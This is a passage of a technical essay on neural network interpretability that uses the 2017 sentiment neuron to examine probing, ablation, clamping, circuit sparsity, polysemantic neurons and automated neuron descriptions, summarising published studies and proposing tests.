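Whether a latent counts as a good classifier depends on the baseline. It may well beat the best single coordinate of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. An ordinary probe is harder to beat because it can use any direction, including the latent's own. With plenty of labels from the same source as the test texts, the probe should do at least about as well as the latent. The latent has a better chance when labels are few or the test texts come from elsewhere, because nobody fitted its direction to the quirks of the labelled set. Even then, the researcher has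 to pick it out from thousands of latents, and with few labels an unrelated one may score higher by chance.

Published comparisons tend to favour ordinary probes over sparse dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, a case study of sparse probing by Kantamneni and colleagues and the AxBench benchmark, as evidence that supervised methods often do better than sparse dictionaries. In the image classifier that Klindt and colleagues studied, a sparse autoencoder found directions that were more interpretable than the neurons, but simple clustering found more interpretable ones still. Sparse autoencoder latents have other weaknesses as classifiers, including a tendency to miss some cases of the property they appear to detect.

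### Circuits in the neuron basis

Arora and colleagues question whether a new basis is needed. They compared neurons with autoencoder latents as building blocks for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For each of four sentence templates, they selected components using 300 pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested those components on 40 more pairs.

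To evaluate a circuit C, they fixed all the other components of the same kind at their average values and measured m, how much more strongly the model favoured the correct verb form over the incorrect one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ means that every such component is fixed. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also fixed the circuit itself and left the rest running, which should bring the score to 0 if the circuit includes everything relevant.

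About 200 neurons were enough to score almost perfectly on both tests, roughly the same as the number of latents needed. Earlier studies had mostly used the output of a feed-forward layer as their neuron baseline, but a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together in that output. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the latent circuits until Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients, the usual method for scoring each component's importance, with a newer method called RelP.

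The two bases describe the same layer just before and just after a change of coordinates, so the factor of 100 suggests that the neurons' axes matter in this model, as the explanation in terms of separate nonlinearities predicts. The comparison isn't an exact control for rotation, because the weight matrix also reduces the number of coordinates.

A sparse circuit can still contain many neurons, however. The circuit took about 200, even though whether a subject is singular or plural is one binary fact. They needn't all store that fact, because some may detect the noun and others promote the verb form. The test also leaves the attention layers running, so the neurons aren't the whole mechanism. When Arora and colleagues included the connections among neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

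In a second experiment, they gave an instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high importance scores. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Rescaling any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. Rescaling a single neuron, which responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 cases.

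## Whether the network uses the unit

The fourth premise is that the network's predictions depend on the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion test removed the neuron only from the probe, not from the network, so it doesn't test this premise, though it is easy to think it does. The result would have been the same whether the network didn't use the neuron at all or depended on it for every evaluative word it generated. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the neuron's value while the network runs and measure how the output changes.

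### Ablation, clamping and scaling

Let hⱼ be the value of unit j that the rest of the network receives. Researchers usually replace it in one of three ways:

ablation: hⱼ → 0, or hⱼ → the unit's mean

clamping: hⱼ → v, a value the researcher chooses

scaling: hⱼ → α · hⱼ

Ablation removes any information in the unit's changing value. If the output gets worse, the network was using the unit, at least on the texts tested. Clamping shows whether fixing the unit at a given value pushes the output in the expected direction, such as towards praise. Scaling preserves the unit's pattern over the text but makes it weaker (α below 1) or stronger (α above 1), and leaves values of zero unchanged.

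All three can mislead if the new value rarely or never occurs in the network's normal operation. Later computations then receive an input they weren't trained on, and the damage may be poor evidence of the unit's normal role. Even ablation has this problem, because no value is neutral for every unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that ablating units in image classifiers by fixing them at their mean did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero. A likely reason is that these units are inactive on many images, so zero is a common value, whereas the mean adds a small false signal to every image. The sentiment neuron's values at the end of IMDB reviews form two peaks, and the mean lies between them, where few reviews end up. Zero is its value before the first byte, so it is normal at the start of a review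 but may be unusual at the end.

The opposite error occurs when other units compensate for the ablated one, so that a unit the network constantly uses appears unused. Suppose a network predicts the right word as long as either of two units carries the signal. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the prediction, but ablating both destroys it. Ablating units cumulatively helps, though the number of possible groups soon becomes too large to test them all.

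A third fault is leaving out comparison units. Changing almost any unit disturbs a network a little, so a drop in accuracy is evidence that the network uses the unit only if it exceeds the drop from changing other units in the same way. The comparison units should come from the same layer and, ideally, be about as active, because a unit that is almost always zero is a weak control.

### What the clamped reviews show

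Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. They concluded that the unit "is not just used for internal computation" but strongly influences the output. The samples support some causal effect of the unit on the text, which no probe could have shown.

The clamp held the unit's hidden value at one of its limits for every byte. When the network runs normally, that value never quite reaches either limit, and it shrinks whenever the output gate closes, so the clamp may have pushed the network much harder than the neuron usually does. The experiment also had no comparison unit, and some of the other units that carry sentiment information might have had a similar effect if clamped.

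Clamping the neuron can't measure how much of the network's normal sentiment behaviour passes through it. If a network tracked sentiment in 50 units, each with some influence on the next byte, forcing one of them to its limit could push the output towards complaint even if that unit normally contributed only a fiftieth of the effect. Ten samples of clamped text would look much the same if the unit normally contributed nearly all of it.

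### An experiment that would measure it

A better test would swap the neuron's value between two texts. It starts with pairs of openings that have the same length but opposite sentiment, such as "This tent is great. I" and "This tent is awful. I". For each opening, the researcher calculates how strongly the network prefers a favourable continuation to an unfavourable one:

B = log P(" love it") − log P(" hate it")

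Call the results B₊ for the favourable opening and B₋ for the unfavourable one. The researcher then runs the favourable opening again, but at every byte gives the sentiment neuron the value it had at the same point in the unfavourable text. If the preference is now B_swap, the share of the effect that depends on the neuron is

(B₊ − B_swap) / (B₊ − B₋)

With invented values of B₊ = 3, B₋ = −1 and B_swap = 1, the share is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.5. A share near 0 would mean that the network hardly uses the neuron for this choice, and a share near 1 would mean that almost all of the difference between B₊ and B₋ passes through it. The swap gives the neuron only values that it takes on ordinary text, although their combination with the other units' values may still be unusual. Tigges and colleagues ran much the same test on a sentiment direction in transformers.

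A swap that starts at the first byte also changes any units that pick up sentiment from the neuron as the network reads. Starting the swap after the opening leaves their earlier values unchanged, so the difference between the two results shows how much of the neuron's influence passes through those units.

Ablation could also show whether the other 4,095 units compute sentiment independently or get it from the neuron, a question the deletion test left open. The researcher would fix the neuron at its mean from the first byte of each text, then fit a probe to the other units. If the probe still reached about 92% on SST, the other units wouldn't depend on the neuron, whereas a collapse in accuracy would mean their sentiment information had come through it.

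Both experiments need a baseline that applies the same treatment to other units, including the strongest of the other sentiment units. Neither requires training a new language model. The 2017 paper reports neither experiment, nor any ablation of the neuron in the running network.

### Two units for subject and verb

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) comes much closer to this standard. It examined how an LSTM makes a verb agree with its subject. The network had two layers of 650 units each, and its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the network has to retain the singular number of "boy" while it processes the plural "cars". Lakretz and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the network gave the right form of the verb a higher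 probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

"The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models" describes setting each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeating the subject-verb agreement test on sentences built from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. Two units stood out because ablating unit 776 harmed agreement only when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 harmed it only when the subject was singular.

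| Test sentences | Intact network | Plural unit (776) ablated | Singular unit (988) ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys greet the guy" | 100% | little change | little change |
| "The boys near the car greet the guy" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| "The boy near the cars greets the guy" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| "The boys near the car kindly greet the guy" | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |
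| "The boy near the cars kindly greets the guy" | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |
| "The boys near Pat greet the guy" | 68.9% | 39.9% | little change |
| Natural sentences from a corpus | 93.9% | 75.3% | little change |

"Little change" means a reduction of less than 10%. With 600 sentences, sampling error is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain a 44-point drop, even as the largest of 1,300 attempts. Zeroing the other units provides the comparison that the 2017 clamping lacked, and none of them consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance. The two units are also controls for each other. If zeroing unit 776 simply broke the network, accuracy on sentences with singular subjects would have fallen too. Lakretz and colleagues found the same main results in networks trained from other random starting weights and with other settings.

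Ablating the singular unit brought accuracy close to chance on the hard template sentences but had no large effect on the natural ones. A researcher who tested only natural text would have missed the unit's effect.

### How the number units work

Ablation shows that the network needs these units for certain sentences. Lakretz and colleagues examined the gates and weights to see how it uses them. When a singular subject arrives, the singular unit's input gate opens and the unit stores a negative value. The input gate then largely closes, so the next noun doesn't overwrite the stored value, and the forget gate stays high until the verb. The unit's outgoing weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so their product with the stored value is positive, which raises the probability of "greets". The plural unit does the same for plural subjects.

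Unit 1150 helps control these gates. Its activity rises between a subject and its verb, even when another verb comes in between, and drops abruptly afterwards. Its weights into the two number units are exceptionally positive for the forget gates and exceptionally negative for the input gates, compared with other incoming connections. While active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their values and block new input. The ablation results and the wiring agree, which is stronger evidence of function than either alone.

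The network also has a simpler way of tracking number, which explains why neither ablation harmed "the boys greet". Lakretz and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to all the units except the two number units. It identified the subject's number well for several words, but around the second noun its AUROC fell to zero, which means it was reliably wrong. The second noun in the test sentences always had the opposite number from the subject, so the other units were encoding the number of the latest noun instead of the subject's.

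Ten units behaved this way. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on easy sentences significantly more than ablating 1,000 random sets of the same size, and so did ablating them together with the two number units. Ablating one unit at a time on easy sentences would therefore have suggested that no unit matters for number, because the two systems compensate for each other. They predict different verb forms only when the nearest noun differs in number from the subject.

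Something similar could be true of sentiment. Many units may register whether the last few words were favourable, while the sentiment neuron stores whether the reviewer's overall opinion was favourable through a long neutral passage. Ablating the neuron would then do little harm on short reviews and much more on a complaint followed by three neutral sentences about delivery. This is a guess, but an ablation study should include both kinds of review to test it.

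Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the long-range number units almost always encoded the correct grammatical number even when the network predicted the wrong verb form, possibly because the short-range units interfered. A threshold on such a unit would therefore predict number more accurately than the network does. A unit can classify better or worse than the network's reliance on it would suggest.

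### The French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues ablated single neurons in transformers to check what their probes had found. They set a neuron for French text to zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, this raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss in other contexts. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

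An 8% increase is large for one neuron among about 12,000, and it shows that the small model was using the neuron. The activations had already shown that a French neuron is close to zero on most text that isn't French, so setting it to zero there barely changes the computation. The lack of damage elsewhere therefore adds little evidence. The ablation could also miss a rare second use, because averaging over many sequences would hide damage to a few tokens.

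The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller, but with only two models to compare, this match may be a coincidence. The larger model might spread French detection across many neurons, or its best neuron might cover only part of what the smaller model's neuron does. It might also detect French just as well through its attention layers. In any of these cases, a probe could find a French neuron in both models with nearly the same accuracy, even though the smaller model depends on its neuron far more.

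Another check uses the neuron's outgoing weights and needs no intervention. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores shows which tokens the neuron directly makes more likely. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lowercase ones, as one would expect before a new sentence. The lowercase tokens they raised most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model predict web addresses, where a full stop comes before a lowercase name. The method misses any effect that passes through later layers.

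### Are selective units more important?

Researchers often assume that a unit with a clear preference must matter to the network. Morcos and colleagues tested this in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), a convolutional network for ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and a much deeper one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they treated a whole feature map, the outputs of one filter across the image, as a unit. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

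(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean on all the others. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set each unit to zero and measured the increase in test loss.

Selectivity hardly predicted the damage. The rank correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where the more selective units tended to matter less. That negative relation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. Mutual information, which also picks up units with information about several classes, gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues name the sentiment neuron paper among the work that had drawn attention to selective units, and warn that methods based on such units may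 be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy can hide severe losses on a few classes. They studied AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by just 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

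Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit reduces overall accuracy less, but they also found that it does more harm to the class it affects most. This measure of harm takes the largest of 365 changes in class accuracy, which will always be above zero by luck, so it somewhat exaggerates a unit's importance. But luck can't explain why the damaged classes match the images that activate the unit. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

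The two sets of results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say, and they imply that ablating the sentiment neuron could barely change the average loss even if the network depends on it. Suppose ablation raises the loss by half a bit at one byte in every hundred, where the reviewer is about to express an opinion. The average would rise by only 0.005 bits, from 1.12 to 1.125 bits per byte. An ablation study should therefore measure the loss separately at evaluative words.

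The image results also may not apply to the 2017 network, which wasn't trained to output sentiment, whereas the image networks were trained to output classes. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity only for classes and that their results may not extend to selectivity for other features.

### Using a unit and needing to learn one

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that relying on single-unit ablation may explain why studies of selectivity conflict. Redundancy can hide a unit's contribution. Even a perfect ablation shows only what a trained network depends on, not whether it had to learn selective units to perform well.

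Changing how a network is trained can test whether it needs selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss to discourage class selectivity. The networks didn't need selective units to work well, and in some cases learning selectivity impaired them. The paper also mentions a study in which ablating units cumulatively suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

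The fourth premise doesn't require selective units to be necessary in this broader sense. A network trained to avoid a sentiment neuron might predict reviews just as well by representing sentiment across hundreds of units, but the existing network could still depend on its neuron. Training against selectivity tests whether single units are a good general solution, while ablation tests whether a particular network uses the unit.

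### Scaling the H-neurons

Gao and colleagues used their H-neurons to detect false answers, and also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They expected the neurons to cause "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. So they measured how often each model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request.

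Compliance generally rose with the amplification factor, and more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. In the smallest model, however, the tendency to give up correct answers first increased and then declined. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification pushes the model's internal values outside their normal range, so the results at high factors may not reflect what the neurons usually do.

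Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but describe none for scaling, so some of the scaling results could reflect general damage to the model. A model that has become worse at reading its prompt will follow misleading text less often, and one that writes nonsense will give less harmful advice, so suppression could lower both scores without any specific effect on compliance. General damage is a less natural explanation for the rise under amplification, but a disturbed model might also lose some of its trained refusals. They reduced the risk by choosing the strength of the L1 penalty partly according to how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons suppressed, but this doesn't replace a comparison with random neurons.

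Cavus and colleagues made that comparison in their 2026 replication, using 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. The table gives the share of answers judged correct.

| Model and questions | No change | H-neurons suppressed | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

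On TriviaQA, suppressing nine H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The difference is one point, or about five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8, a change twice as large.

Cavus and colleagues interpret the results as a significant causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. However, their significance test compares suppressing the H-neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons. It therefore shows only that suppressing the H-neurons has some effect, which is likely also true of many other neurons.

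The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. Suppressing the neurons made the model less accurate, although one might expect the opposite if they caused false answers. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the automatic judge counted refusals as incorrect. If suppression made the model less compliant, as Gao and colleagues' account would predict, the model would lose points by declining questions it could have answered. The model would also lose points if suppression slightly damaged its general ability. Cavus and colleagues didn't test for such damage and acknowledge that they can't rule it out. Counting refusals separately from false answers would help to distinguish the two explanations. So would suppressing many random sets of neurons, as Lakretz and colleagues did, and checking how often one of them has an equally large effect.

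## Whether the unit responds to one thing only

The fifth premise is that the unit responds to sentiment and little else. Accuracy on IMDB can't establish this, because it measures only how well the sentiment neuron's values separate favourable from unfavourable film reviews. The accuracy would be the same if the neuron also reached its maximum on every recipe and every line of source code.

Even within IMDB, the label accounts for only part of the neuron's variation. If two equally common classes have separation d′, the share of a unit's variance that the label explains is

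(d′²/4) / (1 + d′²/4)

With a d′ of about 2.85, the label accounts for 67% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The remaining third is variation among reviews with the same label. Some of it probably reflects how strongly the reviewers felt, but some could reflect a property that is unrelated to opinion and equally common in both classes.

### Choosing the negative examples

A labelled dataset can be used to distinguish between two descriptions of a unit only if it contains texts that fit one description but not the other. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a "politician" neuron. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians', a neuron for anything political scores as well as a neuron for politicians, even though it would also respond to the name of a party. If the negative examples are random tokens instead, a neuron for people in general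 scores well, because few random tokens refer to people who aren't politicians. The dataset needs both kinds of negative example to rule out both alternatives.

The negative examples in IMDB are unfavourable film reviews, so a neuron that only detects film reviews could not tell them from the positive ones. But a neuron could still do so by tracking something that usually accompanies a favourable opinion.

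### Precision and recall as guides to meaning

High recall with low precision suggests that a unit is broader than the label it is tested against, while high precision with low recall suggests that it is narrower. For example, suppose a quarter of all French tokens are nouns. A neuron that detects French text perfectly has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25 when tested as a detector of French nouns. A neuron that detects French nouns perfectly has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 when tested as a detector of French text.

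Gurnee and colleagues interpreted two grammatical neurons in their largest model this way. The neuron for passive verbs also responded to neighbouring prepositions, and had high recall but low precision. The neuron for verbs did not respond to passive ones, and had high precision but low recall.

The threshold affects both measures. A neuron for French will look like a neuron for something narrower if the threshold is so high that only its strongest activations count. Low precision is also ambiguous, because the unit may respond to a broader category or to several unrelated things. To tell which, a researcher has to read the false positives and see whether they have anything in common with the true positives.

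### Neurons for compound words

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to unrelated things when they probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. The negative examples for each compound were word pairs that shared either its first or its second word, so a neuron that detected only "social" or only "security" could not tell them all from the compound. Many single neurons separated the compound from these pairs almost perfectly.

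On a much larger body of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest activations would have suggested yet another meaning, since 16 of the 20 highest in a search of 10 billion tokens were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The negative examples had not revealed these false positives because they were phrases that resemble the compound.

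Such neurons can still be useful to the network in combination. Suppose three neurons each activate at 1 on "social security" and on a thousand other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 on "social security" and at most 1 on anything else, so a threshold of 2 detects the phrase without error. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word pairs they observed. This works well for two-word phrases because only one can end at a given token, so activations from different phrases don't add together.

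In superposition, a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. If a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. But neurons can also respond to several properties without superposition. For example, a network with two neurons could represent two properties along the diagonals between the neurons' axes, and both neurons would then respond to both properties.

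### Titles, headings and French names

A neuron can also look more specific than it is because its false positives are rare in the test set. Gurnee and colleagues found one that detected the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95. But when they counted its activations in running text, less than half were on titles and the rest were on section headings.

An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a neuron responds to every title and every heading, and that 0.4% of tokens in a set of papers belong to titles and 0.5% to headings. A test set of 10,000 title tokens and 10,000 other tokens chosen at random contains only about 50 heading tokens, so the neuron's precision is 99.5%. In a million tokens of running text, it responds to 4,000 title tokens and 5,000 heading tokens, so its precision is 44%. Recall is 100% in both cases, because the neuron responds to every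 title token, however common titles are.

Headings are related to titles, so this neuron may well respond to one thing, but "paper title" is the wrong name for it. Adding section headings to the negative examples would have exposed the mistake, but only a researcher who already suspected it would have thought to add them.

Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for French text is one of their best candidates for a unit with a single meaning, but it also responds to French names in text that isn't French. Many of their neurons for programming languages stay inactive inside comments. The researchers regard such exceptions as consistent with the neurons' main roles, but stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. Proving it for the French neuron would require defining what counts as French, then searching billions of tokens for anything else that activates the neuron.

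Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at a neuron's strongest activations in kinds of text where its supposed meaning should hardly ever occur, because random sampling can miss rare exceptions. If a million random tokens contain no example of a second meaning, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, at 95% confidence, which would be 30,000 examples in 10 billion tokens.

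### One neuron, several corpora

A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the interpretation can depend on which collection of texts the researcher searches. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

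Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common this is by having pairs of annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences from four corpora. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
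| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four corpora, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the network uses that neuron for anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four corpora also occupy different regions of the activation space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences in each corpus therefore resemble one another but not those in the other corpora. Some annotators were also much more inclined than others to see a pattern.

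Some directions in BERT keep their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each of four corpora into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four corpora, which is still far more than expected by chance.

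The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's output, and BERT does not then apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately. That may be why they did no better than random directions, and the result might not apply as strongly to feed-forward neurons or LSTM cells. But the warning about using one corpus does apply to the sentiment neuron, because the coloured reviews that Radford and colleagues published were all high-contrast examples from IMDB. A researcher could repeat the exercise on recipes, news reports and novels, comparing the neuron's values as well as its top texts, since the highest value in one corpus may be ordinary in another.

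### Latents that miss particular words

A unit can also fail to respond to some inputs that have the property it seems to detect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, documented this in sparse autoencoder latents, which are learned units meant to match single properties better than a network's own neurons do. Using Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, they tested whether a latent could identify the first letter of a word.

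Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It responded to most such words but not to "short", even though the model could name the word's first letter and an ordinary probe could read it from the activations. A different latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. Its output vector was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount along that direction. Ablating this second latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first removed its "starts with S" component, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

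They call this feature absorption and attribute it to sparse autoencoder training, which penalises the total activation of the latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1, and each latent's output vector has length 1. Representing the word "short" with one latent for each property takes a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reproduces the same vector with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. This solution has a lower penalty, but it requires the general "starts with S" latent to be inactive on "short".

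Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial data containing four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When one property could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general property stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. They also tested hundreds of autoencoders trained on language model activations and found absorption in every one. It was more frequent in autoencoders with more latents or stronger sparsity.

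Autoencoders that allowed few active latents tended to produce first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those that allowed many tended to produce ones with low precision and high recall. The model and the property were the same in both cases, so low recall may mean that a latent has arbitrary gaps rather than that it represents a natural but narrower category.

The 2017 network's training included no such penalty, so there is no reason to expect absorption in the sentiment neuron. But the neuron could have gaps for other reasons, and its average accuracy would barely show them. For example, if it misclassified every review containing a word found in 1% of reviews, but no others, it would still be 99% accurate.

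### Descriptions written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used automated methods to describe neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this work and treats a method by Bills and colleagues as the starting point. In that method, GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (0.3%) had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher.

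We would expect low scores if most neurons respond to several things, but the scores don't prove that they do. A description may be poor because it was based on only the texts that activated the neuron most in one corpus, and the predicting model may use a good description badly. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that a high score could reflect the predicting model's skill at finding patterns. Most of the neuron methods in their survey assign a single description to each neuron, which assumes the fifth premise instead of testing it. Newer evaluations measure how specific a unit's responses are, or change its activation and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

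### Rival descriptions of the sentiment neuron

At least four descriptions of the sentiment neuron are broadly compatible with its accuracy on IMDB:

- *Verdict*: the reviewer's opinion of the product as a whole.
- *Recent tone*: how favourable the last sentence or two are.
- *Star rating*: the number of stars the reviewer probably gave.
- *Vocabulary*: a running total of favourable and unfavourable words, whatever their context.

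These usually agree, because a reviewer who likes a film tends to use favourable words, end on a favourable note and give a high rating. Telling them apart requires texts on which they disagree. In each row of the table, one description predicts that the neuron's final value will differ between the two texts, while the other predicts little or no difference.

| Descriptions compared | First text | Second text | Predicts a difference |
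|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, recent tone | "The zip sticks. Overall, it's the best tent I've owned." | "Overall, it's the best tent I've owned. The zip sticks." | Recent tone |
| Verdict, star rating | "The tent is superb. Five stars, though the courier was late." | "The tent is superb. One star, because the courier was late." | Star rating |
| Verdict, vocabulary | "It was great, not awful." | "It was awful, not great." | Verdict |
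| Recent tone, star rating | "Five stars. I bought the green one. It came on Tuesday." | "One star. I bought the green one. It came on Tuesday." | Star rating |
| Recent tone, vocabulary | "After one trip I ordered another." | "After one trip I put it in the bin." | Recent tone |
| Star rating, vocabulary | "My old tent was horrible. This one kept us dry, and I've ordered two more." | "My old tent was wonderful. This one kept us dry, and I've ordered two more." | Vocabulary |

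A single pair would prove little, since the neuron might react to an odd word or to sentence length. A proper test would use hundreds of pairs for each row, with different products and wording, and compare the average difference with the distance between the neuron's class means on IMDB. Intermediate results are likely, because the neuron could combine several of these signals.

The evidence is strongest against the idea that the neuron only counts sentiment words. It outperformed a bag-of-words model, and in the example OpenAI published, its value fell at the end of a sentence whose last words carried no sentiment. There is some evidence that the neuron tracks recent tone. Radford and colleagues described it as tracking local sentiment, and adding one word to the end of a short review could mislead Donnelly and Roegiest's probe, although that probe used all 4,096 units. Neither study shows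 whether the neuron tracks the reviewer's verdict or the likely star rating.

### Negation, sarcasm and text that isn't a review

No published study appears to have measured the sentiment neuron's accuracy on negated sentences or sarcasm, beyond isolated examples. The closest result is its 88.52% accuracy on SST, a dataset designed to test how models combine the meanings of words. Negation should matter there, but Donnelly and Roegiest report only the overall figure. A neuron that failed on every negated sentence could still reach 88.52% if such sentences were uncommon.

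Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal collected English sentences that several leading sentiment classifiers all got wrong and labelled them for 18 phenomena, including negation and sarcasm. Running the neuron on these sentences would show which phenomena mislead it. Its accuracy would need careful interpretation, because the sentences were chosen so that those classifiers score zero, and even guessing would beat them.

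There also appears to be no published test of the neuron alone on text other than reviews. The 2017 results on subjectivity, opinion polarity and image captions came from probes on the full state. OpenAI acknowledges that the model struggles more as its input becomes less like a review, but that also applies to the whole model. Denk's evaluation tasks included spam emails and happy or sad song lyrics, but the networks were trained on at most 20 million of the Amazon reviews, so the results wouldn't describe the 2017 neuron.

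A strong response to source code would show that "sentiment neuron" is a poor name outside reviews. It would reveal less about the neuron's function, because the network was trained only on reviews and so never learned to use the neuron for code. If the neuron has a second function, it is more likely to involve something within reviews, such as the type of product. A researcher could test this by comparing the neuron's values on reviews of novels and of phone cables that have the same star rating and similar wording about quality. A consistent gap would mean that the neuron also carries information about the product.
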